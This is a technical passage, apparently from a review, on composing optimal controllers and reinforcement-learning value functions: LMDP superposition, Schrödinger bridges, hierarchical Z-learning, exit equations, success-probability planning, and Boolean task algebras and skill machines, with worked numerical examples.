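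Coordinating controllers also made them work in more situations. A mixture of three dive controllers, built for initial rotation speeds of 0.85, 1 and 1.15 radians per second, had a lower cost than the middle controller alone at all eight other speeds tested. On a ten-degree slope, a walking controller tuned for flat ground kept the character upright but did not move it forward. Combining it with a controller tuned for slopes let the character walk on both flat and sloped ground.

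The theorem does not guarantee any of these results for the complex characters, because their component controllers were not known to be optimal and the estimated costs-to-go were reliable only near the example movements. Todorov saw the results as evidence that approximately optimal components can still combine well. But blending in fixed proportions is a weak comparison, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that naive blending could also produce the vertical dive if someone tuned the proportions over time.

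Interpolation failed when the example movements ended too far apart. The combined final cost then had two minima instead of one between them, just as it does for the point on a line. Negative fixed weights whose sum was far from 1 were a warning sign. Gentler final costs help, but they make the controller less accurate at reaching its target.

The components also needed the same duration and running cost. For the dives, steps and jumps, this cost had to penalize departures from an average movement, because the composite otherwise strayed far from the examples. The theory assumes smooth dynamics, so the simulations modeled contact with the ground using springy forces, which cannot enforce contact exactly.

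### Fixing where the system starts and ends

Later work mixes regulators to control a probability distribution. A Schrödinger bridge is the trajectory distribution that turns a given starting distribution into a given final one with the least control effort. In *Go With the Flow*, Rapakoulias, Pedram and colleagues (2024) study the case where both distributions are Gaussian mixtures. They compute a linear controller for each pair of starting and final components, and weight it by the probability that the current state belongs to that pair. The combined controller produces the required final distribution exactly, but they prove only an upper bound on its control effort.

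*Lifted Schrödinger Bridges for Gaussian Mixture Endpoints* (Ganguly, Rapakoulias and Tsiotras, 2026) explains why the mixture is generally not optimal. The paper solves a version of the problem in which each trajectory is labeled with its pair of bumps. Removing the labels leaves a mixture that has the right starting and final distributions but is generally not the Schrödinger bridge. The mixtures in the composition theorem are optimal because they have to match a final cost, not a final distribution.

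An approximate mixture can still be useful. Mosso, Rapakoulias and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Density Steering via Gaussian Mixture Schrödinger Bridges and Multiple Linearizations*, simulated a spacecraft travelling from Earth to Mars, using a separate regulator around each of several trajectories. A controller built around a single trajectory used 10.6% more control effort in one test and 18.9% more in another, and it matched the required final distribution less closely.

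### Choosing a small set of primitives

A library with one component for every possible target would be very large. A smaller set of primitives, or basic components, could cover many tasks if their weighted sums approximated those tasks' desirability functions.

Todorov's *Primitives for optimal control* proposed a set of primitives for tasks with a fixed duration and no running cost. Each primitive is an eigenfunction of the passive dynamics, which is a function whose expected rate of change is the same multiple of its value in every state. Each decays at its own rate as the time remaining grows, so the fastest-decaying ones matter only near the end of the task. A learner can estimate the primitives from random movements without a model of the system.

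Todorov's 2009 method also takes account of running costs and exits. The linear Bellman equation determines the interior desirabilities z_I from the boundary desirabilities z_B:

z_I = H z_B, with H = (diag(exp(q)) − P_II)⁻¹ P_IB

Here P_II and P_IB contain the passive probabilities of moving from interior states to interior and boundary states. Each column of H is the solution to a task that allows only one exit. Singular value decomposition breaks H into pairs, each made up of a boundary pattern and the interior pattern it produces, and ranks them by how strongly the boundary pattern affects the interior. Keeping the top R pairs gives the R-component approximation to H with the smallest squared error.

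In the five-cell corridor, the strongest boundary pattern gives both exits the value 1, and its interior pattern is the desirability function of the two-exit task. The other boundary pattern gives exit 0 the value 1 and exit 4 the value −1, and its interior values are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Half the sum of the two patterns is exactly task A, which accepts only exit 0. The closest approximation to task A using only the first pattern has interior values of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.29 instead of 0.49, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cell next to the wrong exit is as desirable as the cell next to the correct one.

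A larger test used a disk with an L-shaped obstacle, divided into 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states. Each task specified a direction in which to leave the disk. Todorov took 200 evenly spaced directions and decomposed the matrix of their solutions, which is much smaller than H. With either 70 or 40 components, the approximate desirability function was close to the exact one. But the cost-to-go was less accurate, and some desirabilities near the boundary came out negative, as mentioned earlier.

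The errors arise because the decomposition minimizes squared error in z, while the cost-to-go is −log z. In the disk tasks, the final cost ranges from 0 in the desired direction to about 13 on the opposite side, so z on the boundary ranges from 1 down to about 0.000002. An error of 0.00001 in z hardly affects the squared error, but it is several times larger than the smallest correct values and can make the approximation negative there. These errors concentrate near the boundary because the approximation leaves out the weaker components, which vary only there.

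Using more components improves accuracy near the boundary. Another remedy is to allow only positive components, which were also more localized in Todorov's preliminary work. Later work on task hierarchies also uses non-negative components.

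## Hierarchies built from reusable subtask solutions

In the examples so far, each component covered the whole state space, so a controller solved for one building can't be reused in another. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a problem into smaller subtasks that recur, such as crossing a room or driving to a passenger. Reusing their solutions is usually difficult because the best way to do a subtask depends on what comes after it. In an LMDP, everything that comes afterwards enters the subtask as a final cost, and the composition rule adapts stored solutions to new final costs without solving the subtask again.

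### Z-learning and a hierarchy of tasks

Todorov's Z-learning estimates the desirability function from experience. After a move from x to x′, the learner updates its estimate ẑ by

ẑ(x) ← (1 − α) ẑ(x) + α exp(−q(x)) ẑ(x′)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the moves follow the passive dynamics, exp(−q(x)) ẑ(x′) averages exp(−q(x)) G[ẑ](x), which is what the linear Bellman equation requires. Q-learning, a standard alternative, stores a value for every action in every state and takes a maximum over actions in each update. Z-learning stores one value per state and needs no maximum.

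A random walk may take a long time to find the goal. The learner can instead follow the controller û implied by its current estimates and multiply exp(−q(x)) ẑ(x′) by the importance weight p(x′|x)/û(x′|x), which corrects for sampling from û instead of p. For example, in the five-cell corridor task that accepts only exit 0, suppose the learner is in cell 1 and its current estimate for cell 2 is 0.2. The controller steps left with probability 1/1.2 = 0.83. A left step has a weight of 0.6 and a right step has a weight of 3, so the estimate moves towards 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48 or 0.8 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.48. The two results agree because the weighted sample equals exp(−q) G[ẑ] exactly for either step. The sampled moves then determine only which states the learner updates and which state costs it observes. One move can also update the estimates for every other task that shares those dynamics. But the learner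 has to know the passive probabilities around its current state.

Jonsson and Gómez use this algorithm in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, within a hierarchy modelled on MAXQ, Thomas Dietterich's method for splitting an MDP into subtasks. In their taxi problem, a taxi collects a passenger from one of four locations and delivers them to another. The bottom level of the hierarchy has four navigation tasks, one for each location. Their states omit the passenger, so each task needs only one value per taxi position. The root task has ordinary transitions for picking up, dropping off and waiting, plus one jump for each navigation task. A jump leads to the state where the navigation task ends, and its reward is that task's value from the taxi's current position. The learner can solve the navigation tasks first, or learn every level at once by running whichever task the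 root's controller selects and updating both levels as it goes.

The jumps make the method approximate. In the original problem, the taxi incurs a KL cost only for changing the probabilities of single moves. The hierarchy adds a cost for preferring one jump to another, on top of the KL costs already in each jump's value. Lowering the temperature shrinks these extra costs but makes the calculation harder, because desirability falls exponentially with cost divided by temperature. On grids of 50 by 50 cells, Jonsson and Gómez needed a convergence threshold of about 10⁻³⁰⁰, near the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic.

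The first test of the method was a taxi problem with 625 navigation states and 3,125 states in total. In the navigation tasks, Z-learning with importance weights and shared updates had the smallest error. Even without shared updates, it beat Q-learning that used them. Its advantage was smaller in the root task, where plain Z-learning, which explores by random walk, converged very slowly. In a second test, with about 75,000 states, a vehicle carried parts between a warehouse and two machines. Z-learning reached a steady delivery rate sooner than Q-learning, but its final policy was suboptimal. The comparison also favored Z-learning because it was given the passive dynamics, while Q-learning had to learn the effects of its actions.

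### Stacked modules that blend stored tasks

Saxe and colleagues designed a module that draws on many subtasks at once, whereas a MAXQ hierarchy runs one at a time. The module stores a matrix Q, whose columns each list one task's boundary desirabilities, and a matrix Z, whose matching columns list the same tasks' interior desirabilities. Given a new task with boundary desirabilities b, the module computes weights w that bring Qw as close as possible to b without making any entry negative. It then uses Zw as the new desirability function. By the superposition theorem, the result is exact if Qw equals b. In one demonstration, a simulated two-joint arm had stored solutions for reaching single points, and it blended them to reach for any point in a rectangle without further learning.

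To stack modules, the designer adds subtask states to the lower module's boundary. In a building, these might correspond to marked spots in each room. The upper module is a smaller LMDP whose states are these spots. Its passive dynamics are the probabilities that the lower module's random walk, starting at one spot, next ends at each of the others. The upper module's solution makes some spots more likely than they would be under these dynamics, and the lower module's reward for each spot is proportional to the change in its probability. For example, if three spots each have a passive probability of 1/3 and have controlled probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are proportional to 0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. The lower module finds a blend for these rewards and acts on it. When it enters a subtask state, the upper module makes a move and sets new rewards, but no time passes in the real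 environment.

Saxe and colleagues estimate how much a hierarchy reduces the number of iterations for a ring of N states with a separate task for reaching each state. Because desirability spreads by about one state per iteration, solving all N tasks separately takes on the order of N² iterations. Placing subtask states every log N states, and repeating this at each higher level, reduces the total to the order of N log N. For a ring of 1,000 states, that is about 7,000 iterations instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The hierarchy helps only when there are many tasks, since a single task takes about N iterations without it.

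In a test with four rooms, the hierarchy brought the agent close to its goal from the start of learning. But the upper module had been solved in advance, so the test shows that its rewards were useful but doesn't show that learning the whole hierarchy is faster. The stacked controller is also not guaranteed to be optimal for the original problem. The rewards passed down are proportional to changes in probability, which are not the true values of reaching each spot.

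A new task may also lie outside the span of the stored ones, meaning that no weighted sum of them matches it. Suppose a building has exits A, B and C, and the module has stored one task that accepts only A and another that accepts B or C. If a new task accepts only B, the closest blend gives B and C a desirability of 0.5 each, so the controller treats C as equal to B. An engineer can detect the problem before the robot moves by checking the fit, which is off by 0.5 at both B and C.

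If running costs are never negative, the error in an interior desirability is at most the largest error on the boundary, because each interior desirability is a weighted sum of boundary desirabilities, with weights that add up to at most 1. Even a small error matters where the correct desirability is close to zero, as in Todorov's disk tasks.

### Discovering the subtasks

Earle, Saxe and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, replace the designer's choice of stored tasks with an automatic one. They begin with the desirability matrix Z for a set of tasks and approximate it as

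Z ≈ DW

where D has k columns and neither D nor W has negative entries. Each column of D becomes a subtask, and W gives the weights that rebuild the original tasks from these subtasks. Unlike Todorov's singular value decomposition, this factorization cannot produce negative desirabilities.

In a maze of 16 rooms, a factorization with k = 16 found one subtask per room. Many earlier methods would have picked out the doorways instead, because they look for single states that many routes pass through. Factorizing again at the next level with k = 4 grouped the rooms into quadrants, so the upper level could steer the agent to a quadrant and the lower level could steer it to a room. On a taxi problem with 125 states, k = 5 gave one subtask for each of the four pickup locations and one for having the passenger in the taxi. The approximation error also fell more slowly beyond k = 5, and Earle and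 colleagues propose using such a bend in the error curve to choose k.

The subtasks depend on which tasks went into Z, so the same maze can produce different subtasks for an agent with different goals. Increasing k can change all the subtasks instead of just adding one. The method requires solving the original tasks first, so it can save work only on later tasks. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (2024) applies a related factorization to recorded sequences of states and actions. The factors are recurring patterns of behaviour, and a matrix of zeros and ones marks when each occurs.

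### One solution for each exit

Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022), in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, use composition without changing the original problem. They divide the interior states into blocks, such as rooms. A block's exits are all the states outside it that are one step away from a state inside it. For each exit k of a block, they solve a small LMDP in which that exit has a desirability of 1 and every other exit has 0. If z_k is the solution and e_k is the exit's true desirability in the full problem, then superposition gives

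z(x) = Σ e_k z_k(x)

for every state x in the block. The values e_k are unknown at first. But an exit from one room is usually a state inside the next, so the same formula applies to it there. Writing the formula for every such exit gives a smaller linear system that contains only exit values.

Join two copies of the five-cell corridor's interior. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form the left room, cells 4, 5 and 6 form the right room, and the building's outer exits are cells 0 and 7. Steps still multiply desirability by 0.8. The left room's exits are cells 0 and 4, and the right room's exits are cells 3 and 7. Each room is the corridor solved earlier, so its two stored solutions have values of 126/255, 60/255 and 24/255, in one order or the other. The exit equations are

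z(3) = (24/255) z(0) + (126/255) z(4)
z(4) = (126/255) z(3) + (24/255) z(7)

Suppose that only cell 7 is acceptable, so z(0) = 0 and z(7) = 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives z(4) = 0.125, and then z(3) = 0.062. The stored solutions give the values for the other cells. For example, z(5) = (60/255)(0.062 + 1) = 0.250. This agrees with the original Bellman equation, in which z(5) is 0.4 times the sum of z(4) = 0.125 and z(6) = 0.500.

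If cell 0 also becomes acceptable, only z(0) changes, and both exit equations now give z(3) = z(4) = 8/43 = 0.186. Neither room has to be solved again. An identical third room would add two unknown exit values but require no new room solutions.

The result is globally optimal because the equations within each block are the original Bellman equations for its states, so correct values at the exits give correct values throughout the block. The exit equations have only one solution, because a second one could be extended with the stored solutions to a second solution of the full Bellman equation, which has only one.

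Most hierarchical methods choose a subtask and then follow its controller, which can raise the cost even when the choice is correct. In the right room, a controller for the subtask "leave by cell 7" never steps back into cell 3, and its expected cost from cell 4 is −log(24/255) = 2.36. The optimal controller's expected cost from cell 4 is 2.08. It sometimes lets the random walk return to cell 3, because preventing this would cost more than the detour. The method of Infante and colleagues uses the subtasks only to calculate z and then chooses each move from z, so it never commits to a subtask.

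### When the decomposition saves work

Infante and colleagues describe four connected rooms of 25 states each. All four rooms can share the same five solutions, one for each of the four possible doorways and one for the goal. Storing these takes 125 values, and the nine exits bring the total to 134, which is more than the 100 states in the original problem. But with 100 rooms, the total is 486 values, compared with 2,500 states. One iteration of the solver then takes about 2,305 multiplications instead of 10,000.

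These savings depend on narrow connections between rooms. If neighbouring rooms were open along their whole shared sides, 1,476 of the 2,500 states would be exits, and most rooms would have 20 exits. An iteration would then take about 30,000 multiplications, three times as many as when solving the original problem directly. Rooms with different layouts or running costs also need their own solutions.

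If the costs are unknown, the learner can learn the room solutions with Z-learning and update each exit's value when it visits that exit. It still needs to know the local passive probabilities, how the states divide into blocks and which blocks are equivalent. It can then use a move in one room to improve the estimates for every equivalent room.

Infante and colleagues compared this online method with ordinary Z-learning and with a version of Q-learning that chooses among the same subtasks and uses the same information about equivalent rooms. They ran each method with four random seeds and measured the error in the exit values against the exact solution. Their method needed fewer samples in all three room layouts, which had 225, 225 and 1,600 states, and in taxi problems with 408 and 1,608 states. The Q-learner's high-level values were wrong at first because they reflected subtasks it had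 not yet learned to do well, and they took a long time to correct. Updating the exits of all equivalent rooms together helped most in the largest layout, which had 64 rooms.

*Hierarchical Average-Reward Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2024) extends the method to tasks that never end. Such tasks have no final cost, but when they are divided into blocks, the value of leaving a block through an exit serves as that block's final cost. The Bellman equation also subtracts the average cost per step from every running cost, and this average is unknown until the problem is solved. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess for the average, solves the rooms and the exit equations, and checks the result at a reference state to see whether the guess was too high or too low. It refines the guess by binary search, solving the room tasks again each time.

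The binary search has been proven to converge to the optimal solution, but the online version has no such proof. In experiments with five random seeds, the online version learned faster than a learner without a hierarchy, in some cases more than ten times faster. On the taxi problems, its error rose before it fell, probably because early estimates of the average reward fluctuated.

### Predicting success instead of adding up rewards

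In *Jump Operator Planning*, Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) plan over sequences of goals. They start with a version of the LMDP in which the controller chooses actions but cannot alter their outcomes. As in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the equation is linear only when outcomes are deterministic. They solve one shortest-path controller for each goal and summarize it as a jump from any starting state to the goal. A planner then searches over these jumps for a sequence that completes every goal in a permitted order. If the goals move to locations that already have controllers, the planner can reuse those controllers.

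Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, drop rewards altogether. A task specifies f_g(x, a), the probability that action a in state x achieves the goal, and f_c(x, a), the probability that it violates no constraint. The highest achievable probability of success, κ, satisfies

κ(x) = max over a of { f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ P(x′|x, a) κ(x′) }

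The first term is the probability of succeeding immediately without a violation, and the second is the probability of continuing safely and succeeding later. If several actions have the same probability of success, the controller takes the one with the shortest expected time to the goal. The method also records the probability of each possible ending, including where and when it occurs and whether it is a success.

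These records can be chained. Suppose a robot fetches a key in 4 minutes with probability 0.6, in 6 minutes with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails. Once it has the key, it opens a door in 5 minutes with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. The whole plan succeeds after 9 minutes with probability 0.48, after 11 minutes with probability 0.24, and fails with probability 0.28. If the battery lasts only 10 minutes, the probability of success is 0.48.

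An ordinary value function does not preserve this information. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a violation, a value of 0.4 could come from a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a violation, or from a 40% chance of success and no violations. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximizing reward therefore conflicts with composing and interpreting plans, except in deterministic shortest-path problems, where dividing the cost-to-go by the cost per step gives the exact arrival time. The exit equations are also a partial exception, because they build a global value function from local ones, but only for LMDP costs.

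The battery example also illustrates their main theorem. If the robot's movements affect the battery only through the time they take, the planner can predict movement and battery level separately and combine the predictions, so it does not need a table of every combination of location and battery level. The condition fails if the robot might pass a charger on the way, so the theorem requires each controller to treat such places as forbidden unless they are its goal.

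This theory handles noisy outcomes without assuming control over them, but superposition does not hold because the equation for κ contains a maximum. At the chute that leads to door A or door B with equal probability, the chance of success is 0.5 for each door's task, but 1 when either door is acceptable. The two values of κ are not enough to determine the combined value, because two tasks that both succeed on the same result of a coin flip would also have values of 0.5 each, but a combined value of only 0.5. The theory composes tasks in sequence but, unlike LMDPs, does not blend alternatives.

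In the paper's main example, a simulated honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain range and drink on the way. It needs a key guarded by a sleeping bear, and it has to fetch the key before the food so that the smell of the food does not wake the bear. Its moves go in the intended direction 95% of the time. The best plan found succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7, and the record shows where the violations occur.

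Finding such a plan can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. In another example, an agent has to repeat a three-part job ten times, and choosing among three subtasks at each of 30 steps gives about 206 trillion sequences. Storing the whole job as a fourth option reduces this to about a million sequences of ten steps, but a search restricted to such shortcuts may miss the solution to other problems. Solving the problem using only the task's rules first also helps, because a plan that breaks those rules cannot succeed.

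Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their controllers can be too cautious, because any risk of a violation counts directly against success. Their search also fixes the order of subtasks in advance. When outcomes are noisy, a plan that could change after a setback might do better. They leave computing such plans to future work.

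## Goals joined by OR, AND and NOT in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far mostly store values in tables and need to know the passive dynamics, at least around the current state. Both are impractical for an agent that sees its surroundings as images. *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2019) extended the composition rule to soft Q-functions, which a neural network can learn from experience.

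### Combining soft Q-functions

Their agent chooses among a fixed set of actions, each with only one possible outcome. All tasks have the same transitions and the same rewards, except in the absorbing states that end an episode. The agent has already learned the optimal soft Q-functions Q₁, …, Q_K for K tasks. A new task has the final reward

r = τ log Σ w_k exp(r_k/τ)

in every absorbing state, where the weights w_k are non-negative and sum to 1. The theorem gives the new task's optimal soft Q-function as

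Q(s, a) = τ log Σ w_k exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ)

in every state, with no further learning.

The proof follows Todorov's. Let Z(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and let s′ be the state that action a leads to. The soft Bellman equation then becomes

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) Σ π̄(a′|s′) Z(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. This equation is linear in Z and is the same for every task outside the absorbing states, so superposition applies as it does in an LMDP.

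In the five-cell corridor, the composed Boltzmann policy is the same as the earlier LMDP controller. In cell 1, with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, stepping left has a Z of 204/255 in task A and 0 in task B, and stepping right has a Z of 48/255 in both. Weights of 1/2 give 102/255 for left and 48/255 for right, so the policy steps left with probability 102/150 = 0.68.

As the temperature τ falls to zero, the KL penalty vanishes, the weights lose their influence, and the formula becomes a plain maximum, Q = max Q_k. Suppose an action has a value of 1 in one task and 0 in another. At τ = 1, its composite value is 0.93 if the first task has a weight of 0.9, but 0.16 if the weight is 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the two values are 0.999 and 0.977. An engineer who wants to use the weights to set the relative importance of the goals therefore has to accept a more random policy.

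Generalized policy improvement also takes the maximum of stored Q-functions, but it usually guarantees only a policy at least as good as the stored ones. Under the conditions of this theorem, the maximum is optimal.

### Collecting coloured objects

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the formulas in a video game. The agent moved around a walled grid containing six objects, one for each combination of two shapes (square and circle) and three colours (blue, beige and purple). Its input was an 84-by-84-pixel image. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, and collecting a correct object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. A separate network learned each base task over 1.5 million steps.

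Taking the maximum of the networks for "purple" and "blue" gave a controller for collecting objects of either colour. In sample runs from different starting points, it took the shortest path to one of the target objects. Van Niekerk and colleagues observed informally that learning such a task directly was harder. With strong regularization the policy was extremely random, and with weak regularization it quickly settled on one kind of target without exploring the other. Learning the two tasks separately avoided this problem.

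A second test used soft Q-functions at τ = 1 for collecting the purple circle and the beige square. Van Niekerk and colleagues raised the weight on the beige square from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 80 runs of 100 episodes at each setting. The agent's choice shifted from the circle to the square as the weight rose.

### Why noisy outcomes break the formula

The theorem fails when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to one of two states with probability 1/2 each. At τ = 1, the states have desirabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in task A, and 0.1 and 0.9 in task B. The agent cannot change these odds, so the action's value is the average of the two states' values. Values are logarithms of desirabilities, so the action's Z is the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, in both tasks.

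Composing the two tasks with equal weights therefore gives 0.3. The correct Z is 0.5, because each state is good for one of the two tasks and so has a desirability of 0.5 in the composite task. This error can change which action the agent prefers. If another action leads with certainty to a state whose desirability is 0.4 in both tasks, the composed function ranks that action above the gamble, although the gamble is better.

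A geometric mean of sums is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means, so composition never overestimates the value of an action. It undervalues actions whose possible outcomes suit different tasks. By contrast, the LMDP formula overvalues gambles whose odds the agent cannot control.

The plain maximum has the same weakness. In a counterexample from van Niekerk and colleagues, one action reaches a purple goal with probability 0.8, a blue goal with probability 0.1 and a red goal with probability 0.1. A second action swaps the probabilities for purple and blue. A third reaches purple and blue with probability 0.5 each. If either purple or blue earns a reward of 1, the third action is best, with an expected return of 1. But its value is 0.5 in each base task, so taking the maximum selects one of the first two actions, whose expected return is 0.9.

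### A value for every goal

Ordinary value functions do not contain enough information to compute an exact AND, because each one records only the value of the best available goal. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) solved this problem in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* by storing a separate value for every goal.

This method uses standard, unregularized reinforcement learning. It has no reference policy, temperature or KL penalty, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. The method keeps the other conditions of the previous theorem: deterministic transitions, no discounting, and tasks that differ only in their rewards in a shared set of absorbing states.

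The extended Q-function, Q̄(s, g, a), is the value of taking action a in state s while aiming for goal g. Ending the episode at any other goal incurs a penalty so large that the agent will always go to g if it can. The ordinary Q-function is the maximum of Q̄ over all goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues combine extended Q-functions by

- OR: max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- AND: min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- NOT: (Q̄_U + Q̄_∅) − Q̄₁

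Here Q̄_U is the value function for the universal task, in which reaching any goal gives the higher of two possible final rewards, and Q̄_∅ is the value function for the empty task, in which reaching any goal gives the lower one.

In the building, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and a further 10 for leaving by an unacceptable exit. Task 1 accepts exits A and C, and task 2 accepts B and C. The table gives the extended values in a state that is one step from both A and B and 20 steps from C, assuming the agent takes the best action for each exit.

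| Exit aimed for | Universal | Empty | Task 1 | Task 2 | 1 OR 2 | 1 AND 2 | NOT 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −11 | −1 | −11 | −1 | −11 | −11 |
| B | −1 | −11 | −11 | −1 | −1 | −11 | −1 |
| C | −20 | −30 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −30 |

For example, the NOT entry for exit C is (−20 − 30) − (−20) = −30, which is correct because task 1 accepts C and the negation of task 1 does not.

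The formulas work because the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. An extended value is therefore the reward collected along that route, which all tasks share, plus the task's own final reward at the goal. The maximum or minimum of two such sums for the same goal is the shared part plus the maximum or minimum of the final rewards. In the NOT formula, the shared part is added twice and subtracted once, leaving one copy.

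Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that tasks and their extended Q-functions each form a Boolean algebra, meaning they obey the usual laws of OR, AND and NOT. The mapping from tasks to extended Q-functions is a homomorphism, which means it preserves these operations. If a new task can be written as a logical expression, applying the same expression to the stored functions gives the new task's optimal extended Q-function.

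The formulas remain exact when final rewards can take more than two values, but some logical laws fail. With rewards ranging from 0 to 1, a goal worth 0.5 is also worth 0.5 in the negated task. Joining the task to its negation with AND then gives that goal 0.5 instead of 0. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025), in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, treat such tasks with a more general structure called a lattice.

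### Counting the tasks

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give every goal a binary label and define one base task for each digit. In a grid with four rooms and a goal in each, one base task accepts the two top rooms and the other accepts the two left rooms. "Top AND left" selects the top-left room, and "top AND NOT left" selects the top-right one. The agent can select any single room similarly, and can use OR to combine rooms into any set.

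With enough goals, combining K base tasks can produce 2^(2^K) tasks, compared with 2^K − 1 using OR alone. Two base tasks give 16 tasks and three give 256. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this growth super-exponential, but it is only exponential in the number of goals, because a task is a set of acceptable goals and n goals have 2^n subsets. Forty goals give about a trillion tasks. The paper's formula gives six base tasks for these, although the experiment reports using seven. Learning with OR alone would require 40 base tasks.

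Each extended function takes longer to learn than an ordinary one. The learning algorithm reduces the extra learning time by using every step to update the values for all goals seen so far. In the four-room experiment, the number of samples needed grew linearly with the number of tasks for both kinds of function, and the two counts differed by a constant factor.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also returned to the video game, with a network that took the current image and an image of the goal as input. They trained it on two tasks, "blue" and "square", and composed the results into "blue or square", "blue square", and "blue or square but not both". The composed agents could perform all three without further training.

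Supplementary tests relaxed the theorem's conditions. The four-room agent received extra rewards for being near goals, tasks could end in different states, and moves sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. The composed policies were still optimal or close to it for most tasks.

### What AND means when an episode ends at one goal

Each episode ends at a single goal, so AND means ending at a goal that both tasks accept, not reaching one goal and then another. The conjunction of "collect a blue object" and "collect a square" is "collect a blue square". Collecting a blue circle and then a beige square does not achieve it.

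Even this reading holds only if the penalties are large enough. In the table, the highest value in the AND column is −11, for A and B, so the agent leaves by one of them because C is too far away, even though each satisfies only one task. If the penalty were 30 instead of 10, A and B would be worth −31 and the agent would walk to C.

The formula produces a controller even if the two tasks have no acceptable goal in common. For example, if one task accepts only A and the other only B, their conjunction is the empty task, and the agent leaves by the closest exit. An engineer can detect this case by checking whether any goal has the higher final reward in both tasks.

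Averaging the tasks' rewards, a common substitute for AND, gives partial credit to goals that satisfy only one task. With a penalty of 30, averaging gives A and B a final cost of 15 each, so both are worth −16 in the state next to them. The agent would leave by one of them, whereas under the minimum it would go to C. Adding or averaging makes more sense when rewards accrue along the way, as when a robot must stack blocks while avoiding an obstacle.

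If AND means doing both things in one episode, the agent must track what it has already done. Van Niekerk and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by letting the game continue after each pick-up. The maximum of the "blue", "beige" and "purple" functions then led the agent to collect all the objects, heading for the most valuable one next. This worked because collected objects disappeared, but collecting them in this greedy order does not always give the shortest route.

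### Sequences and prohibitions

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the algebra to tasks with several stages. It specifies these tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to OR, AND and NOT. For example, a robot might have to fetch coffee and then take it to the office without ever breaking a decoration. Software translates this instruction into a reward machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. Here the stages are "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee", "delivered" and "failed", and the move to "delivered" earns a reward of 1.

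The agent cannot reuse an ordinary stored skill for fetching coffee as it is for the first stage, because the skill's shortest route might pass through a decoration. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add a record of broken constraints to the agent's state. Each goal in the extended Q-function then specifies both what is true when the agent stops and which constraints it has broken on the way. "At the coffee machine AND NOT a decoration broken" becomes a logical expression over these goals, so the agent can solve it by composition.

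A planner then computes the value of every move between stages. At each stage, the agent pursues the most valuable move and treats moves with a value of zero, such as the one to "failed", as prohibited. The stored skills do not change, so a new instruction requires planning only over the few stages of the reward machine.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this procedure completes the task if transitions are deterministic and the agent can, from any state, satisfy the condition for any move between stages. The second requirement is strict and fails, for instance, if the only route to the coffee machine passes through a decoration.

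The resulting route also may not be the shortest, because the agent optimizes each stage separately. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the robot and 20 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps from both. The skill machine sends the robot to the first, which takes 22 steps in total, although using the second would take only 10. Ordinary Q-learning can then improve the behaviour, using the composed skill to guide early exploration.

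In an office grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps and used them to carry out four instructions. The hardest was to deliver mail until none remained, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed on this task in 400,000 steps. The skill machines built from the basic skills were near-optimal from the start, and adding Q-learning to them gave the best results of any method tested.

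The results were weaker with learned networks in a version of the video game. Average returns were close to optimal, but the agent sometimes failed on tasks with difficult constraints, such as collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute these failures to small errors in the skills, which compound over an episode. The guarantee assumes optimal skills, so it does not cover such cases.

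### Two value functions are enough

In the table above, every entry for task 1, task 2 and their combinations equals the universal or the empty entry in the same row. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this always happens when transitions are deterministic and final rewards take only two values. A task's extended values for goal g equal those of the universal task if the task accepts g, and those of the empty task otherwise.

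The base tasks built from binary labels are therefore redundant. With 16 goals, the original method learns four of them plus the universal and empty tasks, but the universal and empty tasks already contain all the information. Any other pair of tasks would also work if each goal is acceptable in exactly one of the two. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit the basic observation to Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (*Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition*, 2022), who did not work out its implications for composition.

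The new method applies the logic to sets of goals instead of value functions. To solve "1 AND NOT 2" in the building, it starts with the exits that task 1 accepts (A and C) and removes those that task 2 accepts (B and C), which leaves A. It then copies the universal values for A and the empty values for B and C.

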